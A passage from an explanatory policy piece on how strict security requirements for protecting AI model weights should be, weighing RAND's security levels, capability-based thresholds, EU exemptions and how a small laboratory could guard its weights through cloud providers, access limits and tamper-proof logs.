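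A strict rule could also impose measures that don't work. RAND's experts disagreed most about the expensive measures at SL4 and SL5, so a government that made all of them compulsory might drive out small developers for little benefit. Anthropic wants outside bodies to review developers' safety arguments, but says that whoever decides which developers must submit them should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. It also suggests that one analysis could cover a whole category of models.

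These arguments are easier to reconcile if the standard depends on the model's capabilities. A 30-person laboratory with an ordinary model would then have modest duties, while one with a model like Astra would have to stop the same attackers as OpenAI would. The authorities could still give it shorter forms, help with evaluation or access to a shared secure data centre. The main difficulty is finding out which models are dangerous, because that takes expert testing, which the laboratories with the least money may be the least able to do.

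The threshold would also have to rise over time. As training gets cheaper, more small laboratories will be able to match the models that only the largest companies can build today. By then, anyone may be able to download an equally capable model, so guarding a small laboratory's copy would achieve little. The EU already allows for this by exempting models that are less capable than one available for download.

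Until then, the laboratory can buy some of the protection it cannot build itself. A large cloud provider already guards its own data centres, and an outside company can watch for alerts at night. Neither will stop the laboratory's staff from copying the weights, so it still has to restrict access and keep logs that no single employee can alter. It could also publish the weights so that they no longer need to be kept secret, but this is responsible only if the model would do little harm whoever used it. If the model would do serious harm and the laboratory cannot afford to protect it, it should find a partner with adequate security before training starts, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist.
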